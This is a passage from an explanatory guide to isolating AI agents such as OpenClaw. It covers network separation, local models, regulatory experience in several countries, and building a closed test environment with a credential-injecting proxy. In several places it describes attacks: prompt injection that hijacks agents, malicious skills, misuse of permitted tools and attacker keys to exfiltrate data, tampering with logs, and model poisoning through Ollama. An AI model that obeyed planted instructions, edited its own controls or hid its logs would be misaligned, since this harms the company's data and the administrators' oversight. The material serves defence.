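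An unapproved device can be just as small. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), someone connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, without permission. An intruder used it to enter the network in April 2018 and stayed for about ten months, Hindustan Times reports. A similar device with a mobile data connection could also open a disconnected network, which JPL's was not.

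Suppliers are another way in, because even an isolated network has to accept things from outside. Help Net Security's *First victims of the Stuxnet worm revealed* reports that the security company Kaspersky described Stuxnet as a supply-chain attack because the attackers expected the first victims to exchange data with the enrichment plants. An agent's model files, software packages and skills can bring in an attack in the same way. If an employee downloads a malicious skill in the office and carries it in on a drive, the agent will treat it the same as one it downloaded itself.

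Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers by sound, light, heat and radio, but these methods are slow and need malicious code already inside. None had appeared in a publicly confirmed attack when ESET did its survey. One radio method sends up to 60 bytes a second, so a one-megabyte file would take more than four and a half hours.

### Hardware for a local model

A disconnected agent needs a local model. So does an agent behind a one-way link, because it has to both send requests to the model and receive answers. The organisation therefore has to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

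The main hardware constraint is memory. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers set during training, and all of them normally have to fit in fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and users commonly compress them to about 4 bits, which makes them somewhat less accurate. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, so at 4 bits they take up 230 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 115 billion bytes, or 115 GB.

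The table applies this sum to three open-weight models released in 2026. The sizes of MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 come from the website Brain Drip, and the size of Kimi K3, released in July, comes from the investor Tunguz. The last column assumes graphics cards with 96 GB of memory and allows a fifth more memory for the text the model is working on. Long conversations or several simultaneous users can require more.

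| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 96 GB cards at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 460 GB | 115 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Two cards fit in a large workstation. Five need a server, and eighteen would fill two eight-card servers and part of a third.

Speed depends on how many of its parameters a model uses for each token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. MiniMax M2.5 uses about 10 billion and GLM-5 about 40 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer has to read roughly 5 GB from memory per token for MiniMax M2.5 and 20 GB for GLM-5. If its memory delivers 500 GB a second, the upper limits are 100 and 25 tokens a second. Either is adequate for one person who wants a summary, but an agent that calls the model dozens of times for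 a single task would be noticeably slower on GLM-5.

A local model is also likely to be less capable than the best externally hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, so public scores probably overstate open models' abilities.

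Those comparisons also concern the strongest open models, which few offices have the hardware to run. Smaller models can still do particular jobs well. Brain Drip reports that MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2 per cent in early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, compared with 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that good should be able to summarise sales reports.

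Running a model locally does not make it more resistant to prompt injection. The AgentWorm tests covered four models, including MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5, and most attacks succeeded when there was no sandbox.

### Working without chat services or web search

Slack and WhatsApp need the internet, so staff have to use the agent from a computer on the agent's network or through a chat server the organisation runs on that network. Someone who wants a summary may have to walk to another room, which is tolerable for a weekly report but rules out an assistant that people message all day.

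Web search stops working too, as does any skill that calls an online service, so staff have to collect the documents the agent needs before the task starts. An inward one-way link can deliver them faster than a USB drive, but the agent cannot request another page if something is missing. But text from the web reaches the agent only in material that someone has chosen to send in, so attackers have far fewer chances to plant instructions.

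### Updates that arrive late

On a disconnected network, an administrator has to download each update elsewhere, check it and carry it in. If this happens once a month, a fix can wait a month, plus the time for checking, before anyone installs it. That is uncomfortably slow for software that changes as quickly as OpenClaw. In early 2026 researchers were filing about six security advisories a day against it. At that rate, nearly 190 would accumulate between monthly updates, though not all would be serious.

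Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Anyone can download this model, so a machine that is updated by hand will often be running software for which a working attack already exists.

The delay in patching matters less than it would in the office, because an attacker still has to get the attack across the gap. It matters most for software that handles incoming material, such as document readers and the parts of the operating system that deal with USB drives. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files from the ten years before its survey, all of which Microsoft had patched. Fixes of this kind should be installed first, even if the rest wait for the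 monthly visit.

An inward one-way link can cut the wait for updates to hours by sending them in automatically. The machines inside cannot report which updates they have installed or request a new copy of one that arrived damaged, so an administrator still has to check them on site.

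## Choosing between logical and physical separation

Logical and physical separation can block the same forbidden connection, but they differ in how they fail, what they cost and how much useful work the agent can still do. Governments in South Korea, Japan, Singapore and China have required separation for whole sectors, and most later loosened their rules, so there is some practical experience to compare with the theory.

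### How the two compare

An attacker can often breach a logical boundary remotely, but joining two disconnected networks requires someone in the building. Physical separation therefore keeps out most outside attackers, but it does not stop an employee from carrying files in.

A firewall records the connections it refuses, so failed attempts are easy to see. An attacker who uses a permitted connection is much harder to spot. On 17 October 2026, the South Korean brokerage Daishin Securities noticed abnormal access to its online account-opening server and blocked the addresses involved. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*, Daishin then needed ten days, with outside help, to work through more than 60,000 signals disguised as normal traffic and confirm that the attackers had taken the data of 38,490 customers.

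On a disconnected network, the records leave only through a one-way link or when a person carries them out, so an infection may go unnoticed for longer. The attacker also has to wait, because stolen data leaves only when something crosses the gap.

Physical separation costs more in equipment and also takes more staff time, because someone has to carry files between the networks. If an employee does this once each working day and it takes 15 minutes, that adds up to more than 60 hours a year.

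Logical separation allows faster updates. Administrators can update a connected firewall the same night a fix is released, while a physically separated machine that they update once a month receives each fix about two weeks after release, on average. However, an attacker cannot reach the separated machine directly in the meantime.

| Question | Logical separation | Physical separation |
|---|---|---|
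| What opens a path? | A wrong setting, a software flaw or a stolen administrator password | A cable, a wireless link or a device connected to both networks |
| Who can undo it? | Any administrator, or anyone with an administrator's password, often remotely | Someone in the building |
| How does a breach come to light? | Firewall and server records, if someone reads them | Inspection on site, or records that a one-way link or a person brings out |
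| What does it cost? | Mainly time to maintain and review the rules | Separate equipment, usually a local model, and time for every transfer |
| How soon can a fix go in? | Within hours | At the next visit, or within hours over an inward one-way link |
| What does the agent lose? | Everything that is not on the permitted list | Outside models, chat services, web search and live company data |

### A calculation with assumed numbers

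Few reliable figures exist for how often such boundaries fail, so every number in this calculation is an assumption. The calculation is useful for finding which inputs matter most.

Suppose a company runs the agent in a virtual machine and puts a firewall between that machine and the office network, so an attacker has to get past both. If each barrier has a 0.05 probability of failing at some point in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

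One stolen password may open both barriers, so their failures are probably not independent. Suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures affect both barriers at once. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The other nine tenths remain independent, so the chance that both barriers fail separately is (0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.002. The total is about 0.007, nearly three times the earlier figure.

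A third barrier of the same kind would reduce this only to about 0.0051, because a shared failure would defeat all three. Giving each barrier a different administrator and password reduces the risk of a shared failure, which is the larger part of the total.

Staff also move data across the boundary, say 250 times a year. If each transfer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying something harmful past the checks, the chance of at least one harmful transfer in a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025 with either kind of separation. The total yearly risk is therefore about 3.2 per cent for logical separation and 2.5 per cent for physical separation.

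On these numbers, buying separate switches removes about a fifth of the risk. Better checks on incoming files would remove more. If they made harmful transfers ten times rarer, the total risk with logical separation would fall to 0.95 per cent, well below the risk for a disconnected network with the original checks.

The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Logical | Physical |
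|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| The two barriers fail independently | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Half of all failures hit both barriers | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Each barrier fails with probability 0.2 | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| 25 transfers a year instead of 250 | 0.95% | 0.25% |
| 2,500 transfers a year | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| The disconnected network has a 1% yearly chance of a forgotten cable or wireless link | 3.2% | 3.4% |

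Physical separation helps most when the software barriers are weak or transfers are rare. With 2,500 transfers a year, it makes almost no difference. It can make things worse if it forces staff to carry more files. On the original assumptions, 71 extra transfers a year would cancel its advantage.

Comparing only these percentages understates the case for hardware, because it treats every breach as equally bad. A harmful file on a disconnected network cannot contact the attacker, whereas a path through the firewall lets the attacker explore the office network for weeks. Suppose an open path would cost the company $10 million and a harmful transfer $1 million. The expected yearly loss is then about $95,000 with logical separation and $25,000 with physical separation, so the hardware is worth buying if it costs less than $70,000 a year. If both losses were a hundred times smaller, the hardware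 would be worth only $700 a year, which would not pay for the equipment.

### South Korea

South Korea introduced network separation for financial firms in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters, according to The Korea Times' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026). The rule requires physical separation for the most important equipment. A 2026 no-action letter from the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects the firms, restates that systems in a firm's computer room, and terminals that connect to them directly for security work, must be physically separate from the internet and other outside networks.

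Firms gradually found that this deprived them of useful functions. In its 2024 roadmap, *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry*, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, acknowledged complaints that separation was inefficient and held back research. Software suppliers were moving their products online, and most generative AI ran in the cloud. The FSC began to allow exceptions for firms with other safeguards in place.

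One exception, made permanent in April 2026, lets staff use online software from the internal business network if it handles no identity numbers or personal credit information. The Financial Security Institute's *내부업무망 SaaS 망분리 예외 적용에 따른 보안 해설서* (2026, in Korean) describes the safeguards. A firm must block all other internet access and check every six months that the safeguards work. It must also stop staff from signing in to the permitted service with a personal account or another organisation's account. This account restriction would also help with an agent, because a firewall that permits a file-sharing service does not normally distinguish the company's account from an attacker's.

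A larger exception followed in May for AI that looks for security flaws. The FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) explains that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help attackers, and that firms needed similar tools to defend themselves. At first only 49 large firms could apply. The commission raised the number to 75 for the second round, according to its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).

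Under the no-action letter, a selected firm may connect its computer-room systems directly to approved AI and security services for one year. In return, the firm must:

- block every other outside connection;
- use a paid version of any generative AI service, with an agreement that the supplier will not train models on its data;
- require more than a password for important accounts, and give each account only the rights it needs;
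- watch for personal data leaving the network;
- keep activity records for at least a year.

For this one purpose, the regulator replaced physical separation with logical separation and a short list of allowed flows. *"AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융위, 망분리 규제 전면해제 TF 이달 가동* (Kim, 2026, in Korean) reports that in the first trial, AI reviewed internal program code and found many weaknesses in login and access controls at a considerable number of firms. The separation that had kept attackers away from those systems had also prevented firms from using a tool that could find their flaws.

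Between 30 September and 3 November 2026, 37 financial firms reported 40 incidents. The attackers took about 473,000 records and roughly 1 billion won, mostly from pooled customer funds at small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lenders. Investigators found traces of ARTEX AI, an open-source program that searches for security flaws by itself, on a server that the attackers probably used. According to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026), the attackers targeted systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents instead of attacking the banks' core networks directly.

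The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *AI hacking spree exposes cracks in financial sector security* says the first wave of attacks left the separated core networks untouched. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for separation, since the attackers seem to have avoided those networks, though perhaps because they were separate. The incidents also do not show that separation failed, because most of the stolen data was on systems reachable from outside.

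The regulator's position changed twice in about a month. In early October it put further easing of the separation rules on hold until it had assessed each firm's abilities, Newsway reported. On 5 November it announced a task force to replace the rules with an AI-based security framework, with a plan due by the first quarter of 2027. On 1 December it confirmed that it would exempt firms with strong security (Do, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*, in Korean).

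The commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, argues that old methods alone cannot stop new kinds of attack. That is a better reason to improve the outer systems, where the attackers got in, than to connect the inner ones. The evidence better fits the view of Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, who told The Korea Times that regulators should keep separation and vary its strictness with the importance of the systems and data.

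The Korean debate also gives a rough idea of cost. Financial and insurance firms there spend about 9.6 per cent of their IT budgets on security, against roughly 13 per cent at leading foreign institutions, according to Insurance Business' *Korea watchdog presses firms to raise lagging cybersecurity budgets*. A commentator in The Asia Business Daily argues that separation used to block outside attacks quite cheaply, and that firms will need to spend 13 to 14 per cent once the rules ease. A firm with a $10 million IT budget that now spends 9.6 per cent would then pay $340,000 to $440,000 more a year. The gap between countries may have other causes, so it does not measure what separation saves.

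### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had each local government split its network into three layers after a 2015 attack on the Japan Pension Service exposed the data of about 1.25 million people. The innermost layer holds systems that use My Number, the national identity number. The middle layer connects to LGWAN, a closed network for government bodies, and the outer layer connects to the internet. Files from the internet must be sanitized before they enter the middle layer.

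Security incidents fell sharply, according to the ministry's 2020 account of its revised guidelines. Separation probably helped, but the reforms also had local authorities share monitored internet connections, so it is hard to know how much.

The ministry also found that separation had slowed office work. Staff had trouble loading data into the My Number systems and getting attachments from internet email. Partly to deal with this, the ministry revised the model in 2020 to let authorities put most office computers in the internet layer with stronger protection. In 2024 it set out security requirements for connecting the middle layer directly to particular cloud services, such as video meetings. The plan kept the innermost layer separate.

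Ten years after the separation, officials were still working on how to move files across it safely, as one would expect from the calculation above. In January 2026 the ministry's agenda included ways of exchanging data without USB drives, and its March revision, *ガイドライン改定(令和8年3月)のポイントについて* (2026, in Japanese), added guidance on the risks of using them.

Japan's national government has moved further from separation. The Digital Agency (2024) describes a shared network for central ministries on which each employee generally has one account and one computer. The design keeps firewalls and closed networks and adds protection on each device. In a summary of the same study, the agency notes that physically separate layers make local government work less convenient.

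Some of the pressure for change is commercial. BSA, a trade association for software companies, urged the ministry to reconsider separating LGWAN from the internet because the separation prevents officials from using cloud services. BSA may be right about the inconvenience, but its members sell those services and would benefit if the separation ended.

### Singapore

Singapore took most civil servants' work computers off the internet in 2017, and staff browsed the web on separate devices. Public hospitals had not yet done this when attackers entered the network of SingHealth, the country's largest public healthcare group. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, the attackers copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients and the medication records of about 160,000 of them.

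The government's Committee of Inquiry published its findings in January 2019. The attackers had infected a workstation by August 2017, probably with a phishing email, and spent months moving through the network. They reached the patient database through servers at Singapore General Hospital that still had an open connection to it, although the connection was no longer needed. An administrator noticed unusual database queries on 4 July and stopped them.

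Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said that hospitals could and should have had internet separation, and that it would have disrupted the attack. That seems right, because the attackers used the internet to control their software inside the hospital network. But a single firewall change would also have blocked the route they used to the database, and would have interfered much less with the hospitals' work.

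After the breach, public hospitals disconnected staff computers from the internet, and patients faced some delays because ordinary tasks depended on online services. The health ministry then planned a trial of "virtual browsers", which open web pages on a separate server and send only an image to the employee's screen. This form of logical separation was meant to restore some of the function lost through disconnection.

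### China

China has kept physical isolation where it considers a breach most serious. Secrecy rules in force since 2000 require it for computer systems that handle state secrets and prohibit connecting those systems, directly or indirectly, to the internet or another public network.

A 2014 regulation, revised in 2024, sets out a more detailed arrangement for the power grid. Grid companies divide their systems into a production control zone, which runs the grid, and a management information zone for office work. The network that carries dispatch instructions uses its own equipment on dedicated channels. Data crosses between the two zones only through certified one-way devices.

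Even the operator of a national grid has found it impractical to block all inward data. It uses a separate device for each direction, and the inward one accepts only limited kinds of data and checks signatures and content before passing anything on. The boundary therefore depends partly on software again, which is the weakness NCSC and its partners warn about. Some remote equipment also uses wireless or other outside networks, and grid companies must place a buffer zone between those connections and the control systems.

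There is little public evidence of how well these Chinese rules work, since breaches of classified networks rarely become known. The rules are still useful for judging how much separation a given risk warrants. Chinese authorities recommended a separate network segment for OpenClaw in ordinary offices, a much milder measure than the one they require for state secrets.

### Should the last barrier be hardware?

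Vallas, whose company sells equipment for physical disconnection, thinks software should not be the last barrier between an agent and critical systems. He proposes using hardware to cut the connection when security software detects suspicious behaviour.

The weak point is detection, because the cable stays connected and the separation is only logical until the software raises an alarm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Daishin needed ten days to confirm its leak. Keeping the cable disconnected by default works better. If a company connects its backup storage for only one hour a day, an agent or an attacker has no path to it for the other 23 hours, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

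Zero Trust is an approach to security in which the identity and permissions behind every request are checked, even when the request comes from inside the company. Its advocates regard a machine's location on the network as a poor reason to trust it. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent controlled by planted text is already inside the company's outer firewall, so its connections look like ordinary internal traffic.

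That is a strong objection to a flat office network and to assuming that everyone inside a boundary is harmless. It does not apply to a segment whose firewall blocks all traffic except two allowed flows, because being inside the building gives the agent no extra access.

Abrams recommends rules that check which program is making a connection as well as the machine's address. Such a rule can let an approved program on the agent's machine use the database port while blocking an unknown program on the same machine. This helps against new malware, but much less if planted text directs the agent to use the approved program, since that program will pass the identity check.

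Abrams nevertheless calls program-level rules a "silver bullet" against attackers who combine two permitted tools, for example by having the agent read customer records and then email them out. That is too strong, because both tools are approved. He also suggests running the tools that can send data out in a separate environment from the customer records, which is a better approach. Abrams works for Akamai, which sells software for dividing networks in this way.

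The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group for identity security, argues that ordinary access controls check an agent when it signs in and record what it did, but do not supervise it while it works. Companies that sell identity products also have a commercial interest in this argument. Still, a physically separate network needs limits on accounts and tools, because separation from the office does not protect the data an agent was given.

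Separation and Zero Trust are compatible. Separation removes the connections an agent does not need, and Zero Trust limits what the agent can do with those that remain.

### Whether a control makes an attack impossible or tedious

AI has made attacks faster, which changes the value of some defences more than others. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that AI is cutting the time it takes to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack from months to hours. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) also treats the shrinking time to respond as a main concern for financial firms.

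Anthropic's accompanying guide to securing agents proposes testing any control by asking whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Tedium does not deter an automated attacker, so a measure that worked because it was annoying may stop working. According to Abrams, request rate limits, unusual port numbers and extra machines along a route only make an attack tedious.

Suppose an administrator moves the customer database from port 5432 to a random port. A scanner that tries 1,000 ports a second will check all 65,535 in about 66 seconds. If the firewall blocks every port on that server, the scanner can't reach the database however long it runs.

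A limit on password guesses is less clear-cut. At one guess a minute, trying every six-digit code takes almost two years. If the limit applies separately to each address, an attacker with 100 addresses can finish in a week. A long random key also only slows guessing, but so much that no attacker could finish, so it passes the test for practical purposes.

A model's resistance to prompt injection is not sufficient protection. Even at the lower success rate in the 2026 contest, one in 200, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

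The test gives a less clear result for separation itself. If AI finds flaws in firewall software faster, the yearly chance that a barrier fails rises. In the calculation above, raising that chance from 0.05 to 0.2 per barrier increased the total for logical separation from 3.2 to 7.6 per cent and left the total for physical separation unchanged. But even on a disconnected network, getting a harmful document past an employee's check is still only tedious.

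Tedious obstacles also have some value. The newsletter article *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that automated attempts cost money because they require running a model. If each attempt cost $1 and one in 200 succeeded, a success would cost about $200. An attacker would pay that for a payroll database but perhaps not for a test machine with fake data. Delay also gives administrators time to read the firewall logs and disconnect the agent.

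Anthropic sells both AI models and a security product, so it benefits if companies take AI-driven attacks seriously and still deploy agents. The test does not depend on Anthropic's products, and administrators can apply it to any existing rule.

### Choosing by the consequence of a breach

The harm a breach would cause is a better basis for the choice than a guess at how likely a breach is. Harm is easier to estimate, and in the calculation separate hardware was worth $70,000 or $700 a year depending on the harm. If an agent could cause several of the harms in the table, the choice should be based on the most serious one.

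Logical separation is enough for most first trials, because the agent can work with invented data or harmless copies. Physical separation is justified when a leak would do lasting harm and the work needs few transfers. Neither makes a task safe if the task needs both highly sensitive data and constant contact with outside services.

| Worst likely consequence of a breach | Separation to choose | Condition that matters most |
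|---|---|---|
| Staff have to wipe and rebuild a test machine | Logical: one segment with a firewall that refuses by default | No real credentials or company data on the machine |
| Internal information leaks, with little lasting harm | Logical: two barriers with different administrators and passwords | A short list of allowed flows, with an outbound proxy |
| Customer, salary or health records leak | Physical, with a local model; otherwise logical, using only redacted data | Few transfers, with a check on each one |
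| The business cannot operate because it has lost payments, logins or backups | No connection between the agent and those systems, and at least one backup that is normally disconnected | Staff have practised restoring from that backup |
| People could be hurt, or a public service could stop | Physical separation of the control systems, with at most an outward one-way link for data the agent analyses | A person decides on and carries out every action |

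## Setting up the closed test environment

A first trial usually needs only logical separation, so a company can build a closed test environment from a few spare computers, a switch that supports VLANs and a firewall. The company should set up the network and its firewall rules before installing the agent. Otherwise the agent will run on the unrestricted office network until the rules are in place.

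Suppose the company wants an agent to draft replies to invoices that suppliers send by email. The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order in the accounting system and either accept or query it in the draft. In real use, it would read mail from strangers and have access to records of whom the company pays, so the company first tests it on imitation emails and records.

### The machine and its segment

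The agent needs a machine that an administrator can wipe at any time. A dedicated computer is well isolated, but reinstalling its operating system can take an hour or more, so people put it off. An administrator can restore a virtual machine in a minute or two. Running the virtual machine on a computer used only for tests keeps restoration quick and adds isolation, because the host holds no company work that a program could reach by breaking out.

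Pirch and colleagues used virtual machines this way in their comparison of four agents. After setting up each agent, they saved a snapshot, a copy of the machine's exact state, and restored it before every attack so that nothing carried over from the previous one. A company should take its snapshot before anyone enters a password or key, because otherwise each restoration will bring the secret back.

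IMDA recommends treating a rebuild as a normal response to suspicious behaviour. It adds that restoring the machine may not be enough if the agent could also write to long-term memory, databases or outside services. In the invoice trial, the administrator should therefore restore the mailbox and accounting records along with the agent.

The virtual machine goes into its own network segment, behind a firewall that blocks incoming and outgoing connections by default. The outgoing block contains the agent, and the incoming block stops a colleague from pairing an office laptop with the agent gateway.

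The invoice trial uses three segments, because a firewall cannot filter traffic within a segment:

- The agent's virtual machine is alone on VLAN 50.
- VLAN 60 is the control segment. It contains the outbound proxy, the log server, the package store and a test console, the computer from which administrators run the trial.
- The imitation mail and accounting systems are on VLAN 70.

The imitation systems can run on the same host as the agent because they contain nothing real. The proxy holds a real key, so it needs to run on a different computer. The host itself has no network address, and administrators operate it from its own keyboard. Its network cable carries only VLANs 50 and 70, so even a program that takes over the host has to go through the firewall to reach the control segment.

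### The model

An outside model is usually the better choice when the test data is invented, because no confidential data leaves the company and it doesn't have to buy graphics cards for a trial that may fail. A company that plans to use a local model later should test that model from the start, since changing the model can change what an agent does, as Anthropic found with its incident agent.

A local model server needs protection from the agent too. Ollama accepts requests not only to generate text but also to create, download and delete models. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in NemoClaw, CVE-2026-65105, that researchers had used to reach Ollama and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). They used DNS rebinding, in which an attacker waits until a program has accepted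 a domain name, then changes the address behind it so that the program connects to an internal machine.

An agent that can replace its own model could keep a planted instruction even after an administrator restores its virtual machine. The local model should therefore run on a separate machine, behind a proxy that allows only requests to generate text.

### Packages and skills

The agent could download malicious code from a public registry or, if the registry accepts uploads, send data out through it. The test environment replaces public registries with a package store, a server that holds copies of approved packages and skills.

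To add a skill, an administrator downloads a specific version on another machine, reads its instructions and code, and records the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. IMDA advises choosing skills whose source code is public or whose publisher is known, and avoiding any that request more permissions than their stated purpose requires. For example, a skill that extracts text from PDF invoices does not need to open network connections.

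In the closed test environment, the agent's machine can download files only from the package store, so a skill cannot fetch code from an attacker's website. Reading a skill before installing it is not enough, because the skill can download more code and run it immediately. Pirch and colleagues tested a skill that does this, and the attack worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw.

Packages often require dozens of others. The simplest way to get a complete set is to install the agent once on a disposable machine with internet access, note which package versions the installer downloads, check them, and copy them into the store.

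### Data, imitation systems and accounts

Invented invoices are the safest test data because a leak does no harm. The alternative is masked data, a copy of real records with the names and numbers replaced, which is more realistic but can easily retain identifying details. An invoice note about a late delivery to a named warehouse may identify the supplier even after the supplier's name is replaced. A PDF can also keep the original text underneath a black box.

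Masking has to be consistent as well. If a supplier becomes "Supplier 14" on the invoice but "Supplier 9" on the purchase order, the agent cannot match the two. For a trial with a hundred invoices, writing fictional ones is probably quicker than properly checking masked ones.

The invented data should include awkward cases, such as a duplicate invoice, a total that does not add up, a changed bank account number and a hidden instruction to the agent. Suppliers' email addresses can end in ".test", a domain ending reserved for testing, so a stray message cannot reach a real company.

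The imitation mail server can be an ordinary mail program with no outside connection. For the accounting system, the company can install a second copy of the software it already uses or write a small program that returns prepared answers. The second copy is better if the licence allows it, because the agent will see the same menus and error messages as in real use. A small program is cheaper but will probably miss some of the situations that confuse an agent.

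If the real accounting system runs at a cloud provider, the imitation needs a separate customer account there, not just a separate project, because one token may give access to the whole account, as it did at PocketOS.

The agent also needs accounts that work only in the test environment. IMDA recommends creating identities, accounts, tokens and datasets solely for the agent instead of reusing anyone's personal credentials. The passwords for the imitation systems should be new, and neither system should use the company's login server. An attacker who steals these passwords can then log in only to systems that contain invented data. The one exception is the account with the model provider, which is real and costs money, so it should be separate from the company's other accounts and have a low spending limit.

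### How the outbound proxy works

The agent needs the provider's access key to use the outside model. If the key is on the agent's machine, anyone who misleads the agent can get it to read and send out the key. Credential injection avoids this by keeping the key on the proxy and giving the agent a meaningless text placeholder instead.

When the invoice agent asks the model to draft a reply, the request passes through these steps:

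1. The agent's software writes the request, with the placeholder where the key belongs, and sends it to the proxy. The firewall blocks every other way out to the internet.
2. The proxy decrypts the request. An administrator has set up the agent's machine to trust the proxy's certificate, so the software accepts the proxy as the other end of the encrypted connection.
3. The proxy compares the destination, the type of request and the part of the site with its list. If they do not match an entry, it refuses the request and records the attempt.
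4. The proxy looks up the destination's address and refuses the request if the address is private, which also blocks simple forms of DNS rebinding.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, which it gets from a vault, a protected store for secrets.
6. The proxy opens a new encrypted connection to the model provider, checks the provider's certificate and forwards the request.
7. The proxy passes the answer back to the agent and records the time, destination and size.

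The proxy has to check the destination before it inserts the key. Otherwise, an attacker could get the key by having the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's own website.

IMDA recommends that the real credentials be short-lived, limited to what the task needs, and unusable after use. Some services issue only long-lasting keys. The proxy can still keep these keys away from the agent, but someone has to replace them regularly.

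The proxy must also be protected from the agent. The password tool fnox can run a proxy on the same computer as a coding agent, but fnox's *Credential proxy* cautions that placeholders do not stop other access by the same user. If the agent and proxy share a user account, the agent may be able to read the real key from the proxy's files. Putting the proxy on another computer removes this problem.

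Key injection does not work with every connection. Docker's proxy inserts keys only into encrypted web requests. It forwards permitted unencrypted requests without adding a key or removing one the program supplied. Programs that accept only the destination's own certificate also fail, because the proxy presents a different one. Administrators often exempt such programs from decryption, but then the proxy cannot inspect their requests or insert a key.

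### What a hijacked agent can still do

Credential injection protects the key from theft. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, explains in *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* that an attacker who takes over the sandbox gets only tokens that work through the trusted proxy and are useless on the attacker's own computer.

But a hijacked agent can still use the service through the proxy, with all the rights of the real key. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, an agent with access to Slack can post in any channel open to its token, and one allowed to send deletion requests to GitHub can delete repositories. In the PocketOS case, injection would have kept the token off the disk, but the database would still have been deleted if the proxy had inserted the same powerful token and allowed deletion requests.

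An attacker can also misuse a permitted service with their own key. Suppose a planted instruction contains the attacker's key for the same model provider and tells the agent to upload the supplier list with it. A proxy that checks only the destination forwards the request, and the data arrives in the attacker's account. The proxy should therefore refuse any request to the provider that carries a key instead of the placeholder.

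Limiting the agent's requests to the model reduces the damage from a data leak but does not prevent it. An agent that handles 40 invoices a day and calls the model five times for each needs 200 requests. A proxy that allows 300 requests a day of up to 100 kilobytes each leaves room for busy days, but it also lets out up to 30 megabytes a day. At most companies, that is enough to hold every supplier's name, address and bank details. Using invented data in the test environment is better protection, since the request limit mainly controls cost.

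### Controls the agent cannot change

Firewall rules don't reliably constrain an agent that can edit them, because a planted instruction could lead it to open a connection, use it and close it again. IMDA therefore advises enforcing outbound rules, logging and the off switch from a separate system that the agent cannot access or modify.

In the invoice trial, that system is the control segment. The firewall, switch and proxy accept administrators' logins only from the test console, and the firewall blocks the agent's machine from connecting to the console.

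Logs need the same protection because an attacker who has used the agent will want to hide the evidence. Pirch and colleagues altered log files on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. OpenClaw also writes its log to a temporary folder by default, and IMDA warns that restarting the computer clears it. The agent's machine should send each record to the log server immediately, and the server should accept new records without letting the sender change old ones.

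A hijacked agent can still send false records, but the firewall and proxy keep their own, so an administrator can check the agent's records against those. If the agent's log shows 10 model requests in an hour and the proxy's shows 90, something on the machine is making requests that are missing from the agent's log.

The off switch must work even if the agent has stopped responding. Administrators can disable the test host's port on the network switch, which cuts its connections at once. A new firewall rule may leave existing connections open, and typing "stop" in a chat works only if the agent gateway processes the message. After disabling the port, the administrator cancels the model API key with the provider, pauses the virtual machine and saves a copy of it for investigation before restoring the snapshot.

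### NemoClaw as a ready-made version

NVIDIA's NemoClaw combines several of these parts. It runs OpenClaw in a container and controls the container from outside with OpenShell, another NVIDIA program. It has been available as an early preview since 16 March 2026, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list versions up to 0.0.145.

When NemoClaw runs on Docker, the agent's container has no network connection. Its requests travel over a private channel to a supervisor program, which checks the destination, the port and the program making the request. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell records the hash of each program the first time it runs. If someone later replaces the program, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection. This check does not stop a planted instruction from directing the approved program.

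OpenShell also handles credential injection by storing the keys and giving the agent placeholders. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* notes that even the command-line tool cannot read the stored values back. In a typical single-machine installation, though, the keys are on the same computer as the agent, so a program that escapes from the container may be able to reach them.

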